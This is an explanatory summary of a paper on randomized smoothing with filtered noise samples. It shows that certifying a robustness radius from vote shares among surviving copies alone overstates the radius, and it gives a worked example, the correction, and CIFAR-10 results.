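Smoothing lets the attacker and the noise move an image anywhere in the space of pixel values, including to points that aren't valid images, which seems wasteful. Earlier methods by Kou and colleagues and by Voráček and Hein build known limits on the inputs into the certificate. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, September 2026) instead studies restricting which noisy copies count. The attacker keeps the same freedom, but the system discards copies that fail some test and counts votes only among the rest. The test might be whether a copy is feasible, or whether the classifier is confident about it.

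If a system discards some noisy copies, the denominator of its vote share changes with the image. Suppose it discards nine copies out of ten, and nine tenths of the survivors vote for one label. The reported share is 0.9, but the probability that a random copy survives and votes for that label is only 0.09. The smoothing theorem limits how fast this probability can change as the attacker moves the image. It doesn't apply to the reported share, because the probability of surviving changes too.

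Khilji and colleagues give a one-dimensional example with σ = 1, in which only noisy values below −1 or above 1 are kept and each is labeled by its sign. For an input at −0.1, 57.6% of the surviving values are negative. Putting the two labels' shares of the surviving values into the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the majority label changes at 0, which is 0.1 away. The correct calculation uses the probability that a noisy value both survives and has a given label, which is Φ(−0.9) for negative and Φ(−1.1) for positive. This gives a radius of ½(−0.9 + 1.1) = 0.1, exactly the distance to the boundary.

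This correction works for any fixed filter and needs no extra evaluations, since the discarded copies stay in the total count. The usual formula, applied to shares of the surviving copies, is valid if the accepted set is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The set of images with all values between 0 and 1 is convex, so a system could truncate the noise at those limits and keep the usual formula with the original σ. The truncated noise would be milder, which might help the base classifier, but a diffusion model trained on full Gaussian noise might handle it less well. Natural photographs do not form a convex set, since the average of two photographs is usually not a plausible photograph, so a filter that used a generative model to reject unnatural images would generally need the correction.

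Khilji and colleagues then examined a released CIFAR-10 classifier at σ = 0.25 with a filter that keeps only copies classified with more than 90% confidence. At radius 0.5, they got a certified accuracy of 60.1% when they used only each class's share of the surviving copies, but the valid calculation gave 32.0%. Ordinary smoothing without the filter gave 39.2%. In a separate search over 128 selected images, they confirmed 12 cases in which the label changed inside the radius calculated from the surviving copies alone.

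For some nonconvex filters, a bound on the spread of the copies that pass the filter gives a larger valid radius than the general correction does. On 2,000 images from CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set, this bound certified 892 at radius 0.2, the general correction certified 725, and smoothing without a filter certified 948.
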